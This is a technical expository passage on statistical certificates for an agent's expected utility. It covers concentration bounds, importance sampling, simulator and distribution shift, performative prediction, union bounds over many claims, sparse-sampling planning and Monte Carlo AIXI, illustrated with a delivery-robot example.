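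A better formula can still narrow the margin. Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, study quantities with a known floor but no known ceiling. A floor is all that a lower bound needs, since rare good outcomes that the runs miss can only raise the true average. The simplest version of their approach takes a few lines. Add 1,000,000 to every utility, so that the shifted values $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are never negative, and call their expected value $\mu$. The runs are independent, so the product of the ratios $x_i/\mu$ has an expected value of 1, and by Markov's inequality it exceeds $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. Rearranging gives

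$$\mu \ge \delta^{1/n}\,(x_1 x_2 \cdots x_n)^{1/n},$$

except with probability at most $\delta$. Subtracting the million again turns this into a certificate. In a sharper version, $1 - t + t\,x_i/\mu$ replaces each ratio, and the agent picks the most favourable $t$ between 0 and 1 after seeing the runs. Zhu and Duchi prove that this is still valid, which Wang and Zhao had conjectured in 2003.

If none of the 1,000 runs contains an accident, the simple version has a margin of about 4,600, a tenth of Hoeffding's. No valid rule can do noticeably better, because 1,000 accident-free runs cannot rule out an accident rate of 0.46% at $\delta = 0.01$, and accidents at that rate would lower expected utility by 4,600 a day. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take 46 million accident-free runs.

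Without a known floor on utility, no number of runs is enough to guarantee a useful lower bound on its expected value. Suppose a rule with $\delta = 0.01$ gives $L = 0.66$ whenever all 1,000 runs have a utility of 0.70, and a planner's utility is 0.70 on 99.61% of days and −10 on the rest. Its expected utility is 0.658, so the bound is false, yet it has a 2% chance of producing 1,000 runs of 0.70. The rule therefore fails twice as often as $\delta$ allows. Choosing a lower $L$ doesn't help, because a large enough loss on the same days would push the expected utility below any $L$. A proof in *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) uses the same construction.

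Bahadur and Savage had already proved a stronger result in 1956. As Zhu and Duchi state it, a test of the mean that is valid for every distribution with a finite mean can detect a true difference with probability at most its own error rate. So for the robot, a valid rule would produce a finite lower bound with probability at most $\delta$, however good the planner is.

### Importance sampling, variance bounds and clipping

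An agent that knows what causes a disaster can use importance sampling to make the cause common in simulation and correct for this afterwards. The agent draws the simulator's inputs $X$ from a new distribution $\tilde p$ instead of the original distribution $p$, and multiplies each result by $p(X)/\tilde p(X)$. The average of these weighted results still has the right expected value.

Suppose the planner hits someone exactly when there is black ice at a certain junction, which the simulator produces on one day in 10,000. The robot raises this to one day in two. Each icy day then has a weight of $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$, so an accident counts as a loss of 200 instead of 1,000,000. With 1,000 runs, Hoeffding's margin for the average loss is now 9.6. The robot finds that the average loss from accidents is about 100 a day, an estimate precise enough to reject the planner.

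Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that accurate estimation takes about $\exp(D(\nu\,\|\,\tilde p))$ runs in a fairly general setting. Here $D$ is the relative entropy from the Chernoff bound, extended to general distributions, and $\nu$ is the distribution the agent wants to know about. For accidents, $\nu$ is the distribution of days on which an accident happens. The formula gives 10,000 runs for plain simulation and 2 for the version with ice on half the days. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that an agent that makes far fewer runs will probably underestimate the risk, because it has not yet drawn the runs with the heaviest weights.

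The bound may be false if the robot is wrong about what causes accidents. If the planner also hits people in fog, an accident on a foggy day without ice has a weight of about 2 and counts as a loss of 2,000,000. A robot that has not considered fog, and assumes that weighted losses never exceed 200, will compute a tight but false bound. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) warns about this problem in systems whose workings are too complicated to analyse, such as self-driving cars. It shows that general-purpose methods can badly underestimate the probability of a disaster in these systems while the standard diagnostic checks look fine.

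Their remedy is to train a neural network to enclose all the dangerous inputs, even if it also encloses some safe ones, and to base the sampling on that larger set. A poor network then makes the bound looser but not false. The guarantee requires, roughly, that making a dangerous input more extreme never makes it safe. Fog and ice may well satisfy this condition, but a planner that drives recklessly in light fog and carefully in thick fog violates it.

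Alternatively, the agent may know an upper limit $\sigma$ on the standard deviation of its utility. It can then use the median of means, which Lugosi and Mendelson (2019) describe in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*. The agent divides its $n$ runs into $k = 8\ln(1/\delta)$ blocks, averages each block, and takes the median of these averages. By Chebyshev's inequality, each block average lies within $2\sigma\sqrt{k/n}$ of the true mean with probability at least 3/4. The median can miss by more than that only if at least half the blocks do, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of this to $e^{-k/8} = \delta$. The margin is therefore

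$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{32\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

For 1,000 runs at $\delta = 10^{-6}$, this margin is about $0.67\sigma$, whereas Chebyshev's margin for the ordinary average is $32\sigma$. At $\delta = 0.01$, the ordinary average has a slightly smaller margin. Lugosi and Mendelson show that no estimator can guarantee a margin below $\sigma\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/n}$, so a better estimator could reduce the guaranteed margin only by a constant factor of less than 6.

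But the accidents alone give the planner's utility a standard deviation of 10,000, which makes the margin 3,800 at $\delta = 0.01$. The robot also can't reliably estimate $\sigma$ from its runs, because in 1,000 accident-free days the observed standard deviation is about 0.10. The empirical Bernstein bound could use the observed value only because it also used a known range. According to *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022), an agent without a known range has to know in advance an upper limit on the variance or a similar moment, and Bahadur and Savage's result shows that it can't do without one.

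The easiest way for the robot to narrow the range is to clip the utilities, replacing every value below −1 with −1. The range is then 2, and the margin for 1,000 runs is 0.096. If the runs average 0.70, then $L = 0.60$. This is a correct lower bound on the expected clipped utility, which is about 0.70, but the planner's real expected utility is −99. Raising the worst outcomes raises the average, so a lower bound on the clipped average may not hold for the original one. Clipping from above can only lower the average, so the bound still holds, as it does when unfinished runs are counted as 0.

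To turn the certificate into a lower bound on $V(\pi)$, the robot must subtract the expected loss that clipping removed. If its engineers can show from the design of the brakes that accidents happen on at most one day in $10^8$, that loss is at most 0.01 and the certificate is useful again. Without such an argument, the robot has a bound only on the clipped utility, under which hitting a pedestrian is no worse than a day with a utility of −1, and its designers do not hold that preference.

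### When expected utility does not exist

Large finite losses make $V(\pi)$ hard to estimate, and if utilities are unbounded, it may have no finite value. The robot's simulator avoids this problem because it has only $2^{200}$ possible days. An agent like AIXI, however, averages over every computable environment. *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) proves that if such an agent's utility is unbounded, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined.

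De Blanc assumes that the agent's prior gives every computable environment a positive probability, and that a program can compute a positive lower limit on this probability from the environment's description. Utility depends on the agent's infinite sequence of perceptions. It must also be computably unbounded, which means a program can take any number and find an initial stretch of perceptions that guarantees a utility above that number.

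The proof constructs environments whose utilities grow faster than their probabilities shrink. Let $B(j)$ be the largest number that any of the first $j$ programs outputs on input 0. No computable function stays above $B$ from some point on, because a program could use such a function to output a number larger than $B$ allows. For each $j$, there is an environment that repeats the agent's perceptions so far and then supplies a sequence whose utility is at least $B(j)$. Its probability is at least $1/g(j)$ for some computable function $g$. Since $B(j)$ is at least $g(j)$ for infinitely many $j$, infinitely many environments each add at least 1 to the expected utility, so the sum cannot converge.

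These environments do not depend on what the agent does, so the problem affects every policy. They are also consistent with everything the agent has observed, so experience does not rule them out. If utility is unbounded both above and below, expected utility is undefined for every policy. If utility is bounded below but not above, expected utility is infinite for every policy, so every finite lower bound is true and none helps the agent choose.

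De Blanc finds the assumption that utility depends only on perceptions the most questionable, because people care about their families and not just about perceiving them. The assumption of unbounded utility is easier to drop. If utility is bounded, its expectation always exists, which is one reason to score utility from 0 to 1, as Leike and Hutter do.

### The simulator, the test pool and the world

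Even with utilities between 0 and 1, a certificate applies only to the distribution that produced the runs. An agent can allow for an imperfect simulator if it knows how far off the simulator could be. The usual measure is the total variation distance $\tau$, the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and the world give to any event. For utilities between 0 and 1,

$$V(\pi) = \int_0^1 \Pr[u > t]\,dt,$$

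and each probability in the integral changes by at most $\tau$ when the world replaces the simulator. The expected utility therefore also changes by at most $\tau$. For utilities between $a$ and $b$, the certificate for the world is

$$L_{\text{world}} = L - (b-a)\,\tau.$$

Small errors in a simulator can add up to a large $\tau$. Suppose a day contains 200 chance events, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an outcome that the simulator never produces, such as a burst water main. A real day then contains at least one such outcome with probability $1 - 0.999^{200}$, or 18%. Subtracting 0.18 lowers the robot's certificate from 0.661 to 0.48. If utility can fall to −1,000,000, even a $\tau$ of one in a million lowers the certificate by a full point.

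The robot cannot learn $\tau$ by sampling from the simulator, because the simulated days have the same distribution whatever the real town is like. It needs real days, or an argument that the simulator is accurate. One hundred independent real days would give a Hoeffding margin of 0.15 at $\delta = 0.01$ with no term for model error, and the robot would then have used the simulator only to choose which planner to try.

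A fixed pool of test tasks has the same limitation. An agent can measure its average score on the pool as precisely as it likes by repeating the tasks. To infer anything about other tasks, it has to assume that the pool is a random sample from a larger set. Repeated runs of one task then count as a single run, like simulated days that share the same weather. With 208 tasks, the margin at $\delta = 0.01$ is 10.5 percentage points, however often the agent repeats them.

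*Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading the random-sample assumption can be. It studies programs that automatically improve a language model's harness, meaning the prompts, tools and memory around the model, by repeatedly testing it on a benchmark. Researchers usually check such improvements on held-out tasks, which played no part in the search but share the benchmark's format. If the supporting evidence tends to be in one place, a harness that looks there first will do well on the held-out tasks too.

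A benchmark built to measure the effect of shortcuts uses synthetic ledger tasks with known shortcuts that can be removed. On 208 held-out tasks, an existing method, HarnessEvolve, improved accuracy by 11.70 points over the initial harness. With the shortcuts removed, the measured improvement was 3.04 points, with a 95% interval from −1.44 to 7.69, so the method may not have improved accuracy at all.

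Their own method adds a second program that searches for changes of format that leave the tasks intact but wipe out the gain. Later harnesses must keep their gain under every change it has found. On the ledger tasks, this produced a smaller gain with the shortcuts present (5.29 points) and a much larger one without them (23.08). Zhu and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the gain that would remain on an ideal benchmark without shortcuts. The bound holds only if some combination of the changes found so far produces that benchmark. Scores on the known changes can't confirm this, just as the robot's simulated days can't reveal $\tau$. The sampling margin is also wide, at 22 points for 208 tasks, an archive of two formats and a failure probability of 2.5%.

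### Sampling needs something to average over

A program that takes a 60-bit input has $2^{60}$ possible inputs, about $10^{18}$. If a policy's utility is the fraction of inputs on which the program answers correctly, and the agent can check individual answers, then 1,000 random inputs are as informative as the robot's 1,000 simulated days.

Suppose the policy is to bet on a hard conjecture, with utility 1 if the conjecture is true and 0 if it is false. The policy takes no random input, so every run has the same utility and $V(\pi)$ is either 0 or 1. Computing that utility requires a proof or a disproof, which the agent cannot find in time, so it cannot complete even one run. The agent might find that 70% of similar conjectures turned out to be true, and it could certify that percentage by sampling. But the resulting bound is on the utility of betting on a random conjecture from that collection.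 Applying it to this conjecture requires a judgement that the collection is a fair guide.

Suppose a theorem says that a program does not crash on any of its $2^{60}$ inputs. After 1,000 random inputs without a crash, the upper bound on the crash rate is 0.46% at 99% confidence, which still allows about $5 \times 10^{15}$ crashing inputs. That bound may be low enough for an agent that will meet random inputs, but it is not a reason to believe the theorem.

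Sampling can occasionally help an agent answer a mathematical question whose answer isn't random. Whether a given number is prime is a single fact, so there is nothing to average over. But each round of the Miller–Rabin test uses a second number chosen at random, and a composite number passes a round with probability at most 1/4. It therefore passes ten independent rounds with probability less than one in a million. The agent can sample here because someone has proved that most choices of the second number show that a composite number is composite.

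All these methods need random numbers, which computers usually produce with a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short seed into a long string of bits. A generator with a 64-bit seed can produce at most $2^{64}$ of the $2^{200}$ strings that define the robot's $V(\pi)$. If the robot always uses the same seed, it always simulates the same 1,000 days. The bound for a given planner is then either always false or never false, and $\delta$ no longer limits the probability that it is false.

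With a randomly chosen seed, the certificate fails with probability at most $\delta + \eta$ if the generator fools the following test to within $\eta$. The test simulates 1,000 days, computes $L$ and checks whether $L$ exceeds the fixed number $V(\pi)$. Fooling it to within $\eta$ means that replacing truly random bits with the generator's output changes the probability of a "yes" by at most $\eta$. The policy must not have access to the generator's internal state, or it could predict the simulated traffic.

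Cryptographers believe that some generators fool every feasible test with a negligible $\eta$. No one has proved this, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. An agent that samples because it has no time for proofs therefore relies on an unproved conjecture, though few people doubt it.

### When adopting the policy changes the world

Suppose the robot skips the simulator and tests its candidate on traffic recorded on real days. This removes the model error only if the traffic stays the same after the robot switches to the candidate. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies cases where it does not. In one of its examples, a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

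$\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the distribution that results when the decision-maker uses a model with parameters $\theta$. A robot that tests candidate parameters $\theta'$ on data collected under its current parameters $\theta$ certifies expected utility under $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, but after it switches to $\theta'$ it will receive expected utility under $\mathcal{D}(\theta')$.

In a toy example from Perdomo and colleagues, a model predicts a number $\theta$ between 0 and 1, and its loss is the squared error. The outcome is always 0 if $\theta \ge 1/2$ and always 1 if $\theta < 1/2$. While $\theta = 1$ is in use, every outcome is 0, so the candidate $\theta = 0$ has zero loss on any number of samples. Once the decision-maker adopts it, every outcome is 1 and the loss is as large as possible. Retraining on the new data switches the model back to $\theta = 1$, and the cycle repeats each time the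 model is retrained.

To exclude such cases, Perdomo and colleagues assume that the distribution is $\varepsilon$-sensitive:

$$W_1\big(\mathcal{D}(\theta), \mathcal{D}(\theta')\big) \le \varepsilon\,\|\theta - \theta'\|$$

for all $\theta$ and $\theta'$. $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. If a policy's utility changes by at most $K$ when the outcome moves by one unit, its expected utility changes by at most $K$ times the Wasserstein distance, a step that *Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions* (2022) uses for the same purpose. The certificate after adoption is therefore

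$$L_{\text{adopted}} = L - K\varepsilon\,\|\theta - \theta'\|.$$

Suppose the robot belongs to a fleet, and the candidate planner would send 20 of the fleet's robots over the ring road, while the incumbent sends none. If each robot shifts the distribution of traffic delays by at most 0.1 minutes, and each minute of delay lowers utility by at most 0.01, the term is 20 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.02. This equals the candidate's entire observed advantage (0.72 versus 0.70).

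The agent has no data from $\mathcal{D}(\theta')$ before it adopts $\theta'$, so $\varepsilon$ is an assumption. It can check how much the distribution moved after earlier changes, but the next change may cross a threshold, as in the toy example. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) uses $\varepsilon$ to widen the margin in a design for self-modifying agents. The paper notes that when a theorem's assumptions fail, the guarantee lapses but the conclusion may still be true. Edits to prompts and tools have no natural distance between them, so for these the design estimates the shift from the rewards after deployment.

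Another reply is to adopt the best model, collect new data and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, where $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss and $\beta$ limits how fast its gradient can change. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that convergence is not guaranteed if any of these assumptions fails. When retraining converges, the resulting model is the best one for the data it generates.

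The model that retraining settles on need not be the best one to use. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a model predicts biased coin flips, and its predictions slightly strengthen the bias. With a bias of 0.2 and a feedback strength of 0.1, retraining settles at $\theta = 0.222$, where the expected loss is 0.2006. The best choice is $\theta = 0.25$, which has a loss of 0.2000 once it is in use. But on data collected while the 0.222 model is in use, the 0.25 model has a loss of 0.2014, so the agent would reject it even with unlimited samples.

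A small trial avoids some of these errors, but one robot on the ring road causes little of the traffic that 20 would. The agent can sample from $\mathcal{D}(\theta')$ itself only after full adoption. A certificate based on those samples comes too late to inform the decision to switch, and is useful only if the agent can still switch back.

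## How does the risk of error add up over many claims?

Suppose the company that owns the delivery robot wants to use the same route planner in 100 towns. It builds a simulator for each town, runs 1,000 simulated days in each and computes one certificate per town, all at $\delta = 0.01$. If each certificate is false with probability 1%, independently of the others, all 100 are true with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. So there is about a 63% chance that at least one is false.

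To avoid this, the company can set a risk budget, which is a total failure probability for all its claims, and divide it among them before sampling. With a budget of 1% and equal shares, each town's certificate gets $\delta = 0.0001$. Hoeffding's margin then grows from 0.048 to 0.068. For a million towns it would be 0.096, and the chance that any certificate is false would still be at most 1%.

### The union bound

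The division works because of the union bound. If $A_i$ is the event that the $i$th certificate is false, then

$$\Pr[A_1 \text{ or } A_2 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } A_m] \;\le\; \Pr[A_1] + \Pr[A_2] + \dots + \Pr[A_m].$$

To prove the bound, let $N$ be the number of false certificates. $N$ is never negative, so Markov's inequality gives $\Pr[N \ge 1] \le E[N]$. This expectation is the sum of the individual error probabilities, because expectations add even when the events depend on each other. The bound therefore holds even if the certificates share simulated days, concern the same policy or come from different formulas.

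If $m$ claims each get a failure probability of $\delta/m$, Hoeffding's margin for utilities between 0 and 1 becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(m/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The number of claims appears only inside a logarithm. The table shows what this means for a total risk of 1%.

| Claims | Margin with 1,000 runs each | Runs each for a margin of 0.048 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.048 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 0.068 | 2,000 |
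| 10,000 | 0.083 | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.096 | 4,000 |

The union bound is exact when no two failures can happen together. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, the claim that a given ticket will lose is false with probability 1%. These probabilities add up to 100% over all the tickets, and one of the claims is certain to be false. Ramachandra and Natarajan (2020), in *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence*, note that some joint distribution always reaches the bound (or 100%, if the sum is higher). No one can therefore improve on the bound without information about how the failures are related.

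The union bound is nearly exact for small independent risks. One hundred independent claims, each with a 0.01% risk of failure, have a 0.995% chance of at least one failure, and the bound gives 1%. A company that knew its certificates were independent could use the exact formula, but this would narrow its margin by only about 0.00002.

Even when certificates are pairwise independent, the chance that at least one is false can be much higher than under full independence. Suppose that with probability 99% exactly one of 100 certificates is false, each equally likely to be the false one, that with probability 0.01% all of them are false, and that otherwise none are. Each certificate then fails with probability 1%, and any two fail together with probability 0.01%, as they would if they were independent. The chance of at least one failure is 99.01%, compared with 63% under full independence. Ramachandra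 and Natarajan derive the highest possible chance that at least one of a set of pairwise independent events occurs, and prove that it is never less than three quarters of the union bound.

The bound overstates the total risk when certificates fail together. Suppose 100 planners differ only in how they handle snow, and the robot tests them all on the same 1,000 summer days. Their utilities are identical, so the 100 certificates are all true or all false, and at $\delta = 0.01$ each the total risk is still 1%. Dividing that 1% among the certificates would widen the margin from 0.048 to 0.068 for no benefit. This is tolerable, since doubling the number of runs would restore the original margin. If the robot can prove in advance that two planners will behave identically, it can count them as one.

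### Choosing the best of many policies

An agent that tests many policies and adopts the one with the best results is especially likely to end up with a false bound. Seldin compares this to picking an archer for a competition by letting each candidate shoot once. A poor archer rarely hits the bullseye, but if enough poor archers shoot, one probably will, and that one gets picked.

Suppose a program generates 1,000 route planners at random, and each gets the robot back to its depot on exactly half of all days. The robot simulates each planner for 100 days. The observed success rates have a standard deviation of 0.05 around 0.5, and the highest is typically about 0.66. At $\delta = 0.05$ the margin for a single claim is 0.122, so the robot certifies a success rate of at least 0.54 for the planner with the highest observed rate, although its true rate is 0.5.

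Any planner that succeeds on 63 or more of its 100 days gets a false bound. The probability of this is only 0.6% for one planner, well within the 5% allowed. But among 1,000 planners, six will get a false bound on average, and the probability that at least one does is 99.8%.

Dividing $\delta$ by 1,000 raises the margin to 0.223. The best planner's certificate is now 0.44, which is a true lower bound. A false bound would require at least 73 successes in 100 days, and the chance that any of the 1,000 planners succeeds that often is about 0.2%.

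Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the policy does not depend on the runs, so it does not directly apply to a policy the robot picks by comparing their results. The union bound covers every policy on the list at once. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all the bounds are true, including the one for the policy the robot picks, whatever rule it uses to choose.

The robot can also bound how far its choice falls short of the best policy on the list. If every average lies within $\varepsilon$ of the true value, the winner's true value is at least its average minus $\varepsilon$. Its average is at least that of the best policy, which is at least the best policy's true value minus $\varepsilon$. The winner is therefore at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best. This requires bounds in both directions, so each policy needs two claims. To come within 0.05 of the best policy at $\delta = 0.05$,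 the robot needs about 8,500 runs of each policy if there are 1,000 policies, and about 14,000 runs of each if there are a million. It can test every policy on the same random days, since the union bound holds even when the claims share data.

If the list grows exponentially with the number of runs, the logarithm no longer helps. In an example from Seldin, a program predicts from a student's ID number whether the student was born on an even or odd day of the month. There are $2n$ students, the data cover at most $n$ of them, and the list of candidates contains all $2^{2n}$ assignments of "even" or "odd" to the ID numbers. Some candidate always fits the data perfectly, but its predictions for the remaining students are no better than guesses, so its expected error rate is at least 1/4. The union bound correctly gives no assurance here, because the margin for $2^{2n}$ candidates is at least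 $\sqrt{\ln 2}$, about 0.83, however large $n$ is.

Counting candidates can also overstate the risk of error, because similar candidates tend to do well by chance on the same data. Seldin describes a refinement, Vapnik–Chervonenkis analysis, that counts only the different ways the candidates can label a sample. It can give a useful bound even for an infinite list of candidates.

Another solution is to retest only the winner on fresh samples, so that there is only one claim to test. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, recommends using bounds from a separate test set to report how well a classifier does. He finds that bounds computed from the training data are sometimes useful for designing learning algorithms.

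### Unequal shares of the risk

An agent can divide its risk budget unequally among its claims. The union bound keeps the total risk at or below $\delta$ for any failure probabilities $\delta_1, \delta_2, \dots$ that add up to at most $\delta$, provided the agent fixes them before it sees the runs. The list can be infinite, so an agent can cover every program it could write.

To do this, the agent gives a program that is $\ell$ bits long a share of $\delta \cdot 2^{-\ell}$. It uses a programming language in which no complete program is the beginning of another. Imagine flipping a coin for each bit until the bits form a complete program. A given program of length $\ell$ comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, and two programs cannot both come up, so these probabilities add up to at most 1. The shares therefore add up to at most $\delta$. Putting $\delta \cdot 2^{-\ell}$ into Hoeffding's margin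 gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ell \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Seldin calls this an Occam's razor bound, because simpler candidates get narrower margins. An agent that maximises certified utility will weigh a program's average against its length. Suppose a 200-bit planner averages 0.72 over 100,000 simulated days and a 2,000-bit planner averages 0.74. At $\delta = 0.01$ their margins are 0.027 and 0.083. Subtracting these gives certificates of 0.693 and 0.657, so the robot picks the shorter planner. After 10 million days with the same averages, the certificates would be 0.717 and 0.732, and the robot would pick the longer one.

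The number of runs required grows only linearly with program length. For a margin of 0.05, each extra bit takes about 139 more runs, so a 20-bit program needs about 3,700 runs and a 1,000-bit program about 140,000. But there are up to $2^{1000}$ programs of that length, or about $10^{301}$, and the agent cannot run them all. The bound makes it safe to adopt a long program once the agent has found one, but the agent needs some other way to find it.

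The bound also reserves some of the allowed risk of error for programs that the agent never runs. If the robot's engineers listed 1,000 planners in advance and gave each an equal share of the risk, $\ln 1{,}000$, which is 6.9, would replace $\ell \ln 2$. Each planner would then need about 2,300 runs for a margin of 0.05, even if it were thousands of bits long. Length-based shares are useful when the agent cannot list its candidates in advance.

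AIXI also gives environments the weights $2^{-\ell}$, but it uses them as a measure of how plausible each environment is, so bad weights can lead it to bad predictions. Here the weights only set each program's share of the risk budget, which doesn't depend on any belief about the program. If short programs are mostly terrible, the certificates are still valid, and the agent has only wasted some of its budget. The agent may use any other weights, such as ones that give larger shares to variations on the incumbent planner.

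Sometimes claims arrive one at a time and the agent does not know how many there will be. It can then give the $k$th claim the share

$$\delta_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)} = \delta\left(\frac{1}{k} - \frac{1}{k+1}\right).$$

These shares add up to $\delta$ over an infinite list, because everything in the sum cancels except the first term. At $\delta = 0.05$, the first claim gets 0.025 and the thousandth gets about $5 \times 10^{-8}$. For the same margin, the thousandth claim needs 4.6 times as many runs as the first, and the millionth needs 8.3 times as many.

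A schedule that halves the share with each claim, $\delta/2^k$, also keeps the total at $\delta$, but the thousandth claim would need 189 times as many runs as the first, so it makes sense only for an agent that expects to make few claims. Under either schedule, later claims are harder to certify than earlier ones, which could limit an agent that makes claims throughout a long life.

### A single decision that contains many claims

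So far, each certificate has covered a whole policy. An agent that plans several steps ahead may need a vast number of estimates to choose one action, and an error in any of them can affect the choice. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) shows how to control the total risk.

In each state of a Markov decision process, the agent chooses one of $k$ actions, gets a reward, and moves to a random next state whose distribution depends only on the current state and action. A reward $i$ steps later is multiplied by $\gamma^i$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is less than 1. If no reward exceeds $R_{\max}$ in size, no policy's value exceeds $V_{\max} = R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in size. The agent has a simulator that takes any state and action and returns a reward and a random next state.

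The algorithm builds a tree of possible futures from the current state.

1. For each of the $k$ actions, call the simulator $C$ times. This gives $kC$ next states.
2. Do the same from each of those states, and continue to a depth of $H$ steps.
3. Give every state at the bottom of the tree an estimated value of 0.
4. Work back up the tree. The estimate for an action is its reward plus $\gamma$ times the average estimate for its $C$ next states, and the estimate for a state is that of its best action.
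5. Take the action with the highest estimate at the top of the tree. Build a new tree in the next state.

The estimates are inaccurate for two reasons. Each average uses only $C$ random next states, and the values that go into it are themselves estimates. Suppose that sampling alone puts no average in the tree off by more than $\lambda$, and let $\alpha_n$ be the largest possible error in an estimate that looks $n$ steps ahead. The estimates of 0 at the bottom can be wrong by as much as $V_{\max}$, so $\alpha_0 = V_{\max}$. One level up, the sampling error and the error in the estimates add up, and the discount factor shrinks both:

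$$\alpha_{n+1} = \gamma(\lambda + \alpha_n).$$

Solving this gives

$$\alpha_H = \lambda(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^H) + \gamma^H V_{\max}.$$

If $H$ is large enough that $\gamma^H V_{\max} \le \lambda$, the total error is at most $\lambda/(1-\gamma)$. It stays bounded because errors deep in the tree have little effect at the top.

Next comes the union bound. A single average is off by more than $\lambda$ with probability at most $e^{-\lambda^2 C/V_{\max}^2}$, and Kearns and colleagues multiply this by $(kC)^H$ to cover the whole tree. To keep the result below $\delta$, it is enough to choose

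$$C = \frac{V_{\max}^2}{\lambda^2}\left(2H \ln\frac{kHV_{\max}^2}{\lambda^2} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

The number of claims is exponential in the depth $H$, but $C$ depends only on the logarithm of that number, so it grows only slightly faster than $H$. Estimates that share part of the tree are dependent, so the proof relies on the union bound, which does not require independence. Each average uses its own draws from the simulator, so it is reliable whichever state the earlier draws led to.

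The formula for $C$ does not include the number of states, because the accuracy of each average depends only on the number of draws, as it did with the robot's simulated days. The algorithm can therefore plan in a world with infinitely many states.

The whole tree needs on the order of $(kC)^H$ simulator calls, which is a very large number even for a small problem. Suppose the robot has two actions, $\gamma = 1/2$ and $V_{\max} = 1$, and it sets $\lambda = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.05$. Then $H = 5$ and $C$ is about 34,000, so the tree needs about $1.5 \times 10^{24}$ calls. At a billion calls per second, a single decision would take almost 50 million years, and the estimates would be accurate only to within 0.1.

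The union bound accounts for much of that running time. If the robot chose $C$ for only one average, it would need about 1,200 draws instead of 34,000. This factor of 29 applies at each of the five levels, so correcting for many claims makes the tree about 20 million times larger. Even without the correction, the tree would take two and a half years. For a plain list of policies, the same correction multiplies the number of runs by only a small factor.

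Kearns and colleagues suggest ways to save time, such as sampling less at deeper levels, which cuts the running time to roughly its square root. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid exponential growth in general. In their example, each action leads to one of two branches, and a single randomly chosen leaf of a tree of depth $H$ contains a reward. An algorithm that can only query the simulator has to search for that leaf, which takes on the order of $2^H$ calls. Their algorithm's running time is still far above this lower bound.

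The robot makes a new decision in every state, so one might expect it to need a budget for its whole life. Kearns and colleagues avoid this by treating failures as a cost. Suppose that in each state the algorithm picks an action within $\beta$ of the best with probability at least $1-\delta$. A failure can cost at most $2V_{\max}$, so failures lower the expected value of a decision by at most $2\delta V_{\max}$. Discounting limits the total loss over an infinite future to

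$$\frac{\beta + 2\delta V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

In the example, failures contribute at most 0.2 to this loss. Reducing $\delta$ to one in a million would make their contribution negligible and raise $C$ only to about 39,000. An agent that cares only about expected utility can add up its expected losses over its lifetime, without needing all its decisions to be correct at once. It still needs the union bound within each decision, because a single bad estimate there can mislead it.

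Restricting the choice of policies can avoid the exponential tree. In *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*, Kearns, Mansour and Ng study how much simulated data an agent needs to pick a nearly best policy from a limited class when it sees only part of the state. They prove that a finite amount can be enough even for infinitely large problems, as long as the class is not too complex. The agent is again choosing from a list of policies, so it can do no better than the best policy on the list.

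### Monte Carlo AIXI gives no failure probability

Many planners used in practice also search a tree of simulated futures, but concentrate on the branches that look promising. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011) built a computable approximation to AIXI this way in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*. Their agent averages over a large class of simple prediction models rather than all computable environments, and halves a model's weight for each additional bit in its description. It then plans by simulating futures from this average.

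Each simulation starts from the agent's history so far and passes down the tree. At a decision point with history $h$, the search picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)} + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln T(h)}{T(ha)}}.$$

Here $\hat V(ha)$ is the average reward in earlier simulations that took this action, $m$ is the number of steps still to plan, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the lowest and highest rewards per step. $T(h)$ is the number of times the search has reached this decision point, $T(ha)$ is the number of times it has taken this action there, and $c$ is a constant. When a simulation reaches a new part of the tree, it chooses the remaining actions at random, then updates the averages along its path. The search can stop at any time and return the action with the highest average reward.

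The square root has the same form as Hoeffding's margin, with $T(ha)$ runs and a failure probability of $T(h)^{-2c^2}$. The search adds this margin instead of subtracting it, so it tries actions that might be good. But the result is not a certificate, because the runs are not the independent draws with a fixed mean that Hoeffding's inequality requires. The rewards that follow an action depend on later choices in the simulation, and those choices change as the search learns.

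Veness and colleagues' theorem guarantees that, with a suitable $c$, the probability that the estimate lies within any given distance of the true optimal value approaches 1 as the number of simulations goes to infinity. They state no failure probability for a finite number of simulations, so an agent that has run 10,000 cannot use the theorem to work out how likely its estimate is to be too high.

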